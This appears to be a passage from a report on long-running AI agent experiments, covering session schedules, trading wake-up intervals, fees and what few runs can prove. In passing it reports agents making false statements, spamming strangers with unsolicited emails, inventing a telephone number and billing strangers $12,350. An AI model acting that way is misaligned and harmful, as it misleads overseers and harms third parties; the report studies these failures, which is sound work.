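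The agents work in daily sessions. When a session ends, every agent has to stop, whether it is waiting or in the middle of a job, and resume in the next session. This schedule prevents an agent from sleeping through three weeks, as one did in a simulation, or running up a bill by polling all night. But if somebody answers an email an hour after the session ends, the agent can't see the reply until the next one.

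During 2025, agents in the village often made false statements, misjudged their own progress and got stuck in unproductive loops. They also had trouble operating ordinary websites with a mouse and keyboard, which kept them from finishing basic tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report a clear improvement with the models of late 2025, which could work on a project for several weeks. The goals changed along with the models, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the improvement is consistent with progress on Vending-Bench over the same period.

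Some of the village's failures would have happened without any waiting. For example, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, much as Grok did within its first three days of business. Other failures may depend on the gaps between sessions, because an agent can read its own false notes in the next session, and other agents in a group chat can adopt them too. Someone could measure how often this happens by tracing false statements in the logs and counting how many first appeared in an earlier session.

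### Trading on a fixed schedule

Waiting is different in financial markets because an agent with money in an account can act at any moment. In the simplest live trading test, the harness wakes the agent at fixed intervals and gives it the latest prices and its current holdings. The agent then buys, sells or holds. Holding leaves no trade in the records but is still a decision, and an agent that holds the same shares for two weeks may have made that decision thousands of times.

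The interval between wake-ups therefore matters even if the model's fees are negligible. Suppose an agent manages a portfolio for 14 days and the harness wakes it every 5 minutes, which gives 4,032 decisions. Each trade replaces the whole portfolio and costs 0.1% of its value. An agent that trades at 1% of its wake-ups makes about 40 trades and loses 4% of its money to fees. One that trades at 5% of them makes about 200 and loses 18%. To keep the loss to 4% or less, the agent must do nothing at least 99 times out of 100, although every wake-up is another prompt to act.

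The problem resembles the one in SentinelBench, where each short sleep gave the agent another chance to stop watching too soon. A longer interval would reduce the number of needless trades, but the agent would react to news later. An ordinary program could watch the prices and wake the agent only when they cross a limit the agent has set, which would eliminate most of the decisions.

Returns from a short trading run are very weak evidence of skill. If a portfolio typically moves by 3% a day at random and a good agent adds 0.1% a day, then over 14 days skill adds 1.4%, while chance typically moves the result by about 11%. The average daily gain would take around 3,600 trading days to reach twice its standard error. If one model gains 20% and another loses 20% in a two-week contest, a repeat could easily reverse the result. The number of trades, the fees and whether the agent kept to its stated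 plan are more informative because they depend much less on luck.

### Who sets the wake-ups

These experiments differ in who decides when the agent becomes active again, and much of what they found follows from that.

| Run | Who sets the wake-ups | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| App Store experiment | The researchers, every 5 minutes | Paying for needless checks |
| Bottleneck Labs, 72 hours | The agent, by choosing how long to sleep | Sleeping through useful time |
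| AI Village | The organisers, through daily sessions | Replies that arrive between sessions |
| Trading on a fixed schedule | The harness | Needless trades |

The $966 that CRUX spent on waiting is not evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 checks too often, because the researchers set the interval. The agent itself made each check cheaper. Muse, by contrast, set its own 40-hour sleep. To compare how long the two models wait between checks, a researcher would have to give both the same task and let each set its own intervals.

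### How much a few runs can prove

One success shows that a task is possible. CRUX warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers could copy the method that had worked. But one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. A developer who wants to hand over app submissions needs to know whether the agent succeeds in 5% or 95% of cases, and one attempt isn't enough to distinguish these rates.

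A test supports somewhat firmer conclusions when every run fails. None of the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test made a profit within 77 hours. If they all had the same chance of doing so, and their results were independent, that chance is probably below 18%. None of the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' test earned any revenue, and the same calculation puts the limit on their chance of doing so at 35%. The true limits are higher, because businesses run by the same model in the same week are likely to fail for the same reasons.

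Harmful behaviour is worth acting on even when no one knows how often it occurs. After one agent has billed strangers for $12,350, an operator has enough reason to require approval for invoices, even if only one run in a hundred would do this.

Reading a run's logs can reveal more than repeating the run. Someone who saw only the App Store agent's success and the total bill would have missed the invented telephone number and the change that made each check cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues caution that such a reading is never complete, because the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. They published their logs, and Bottleneck Labs published the full records of its seven agents, so anyone can count how many of those seven agents' sleeps began while the agent was waiting for a reply, a payment or a customer.
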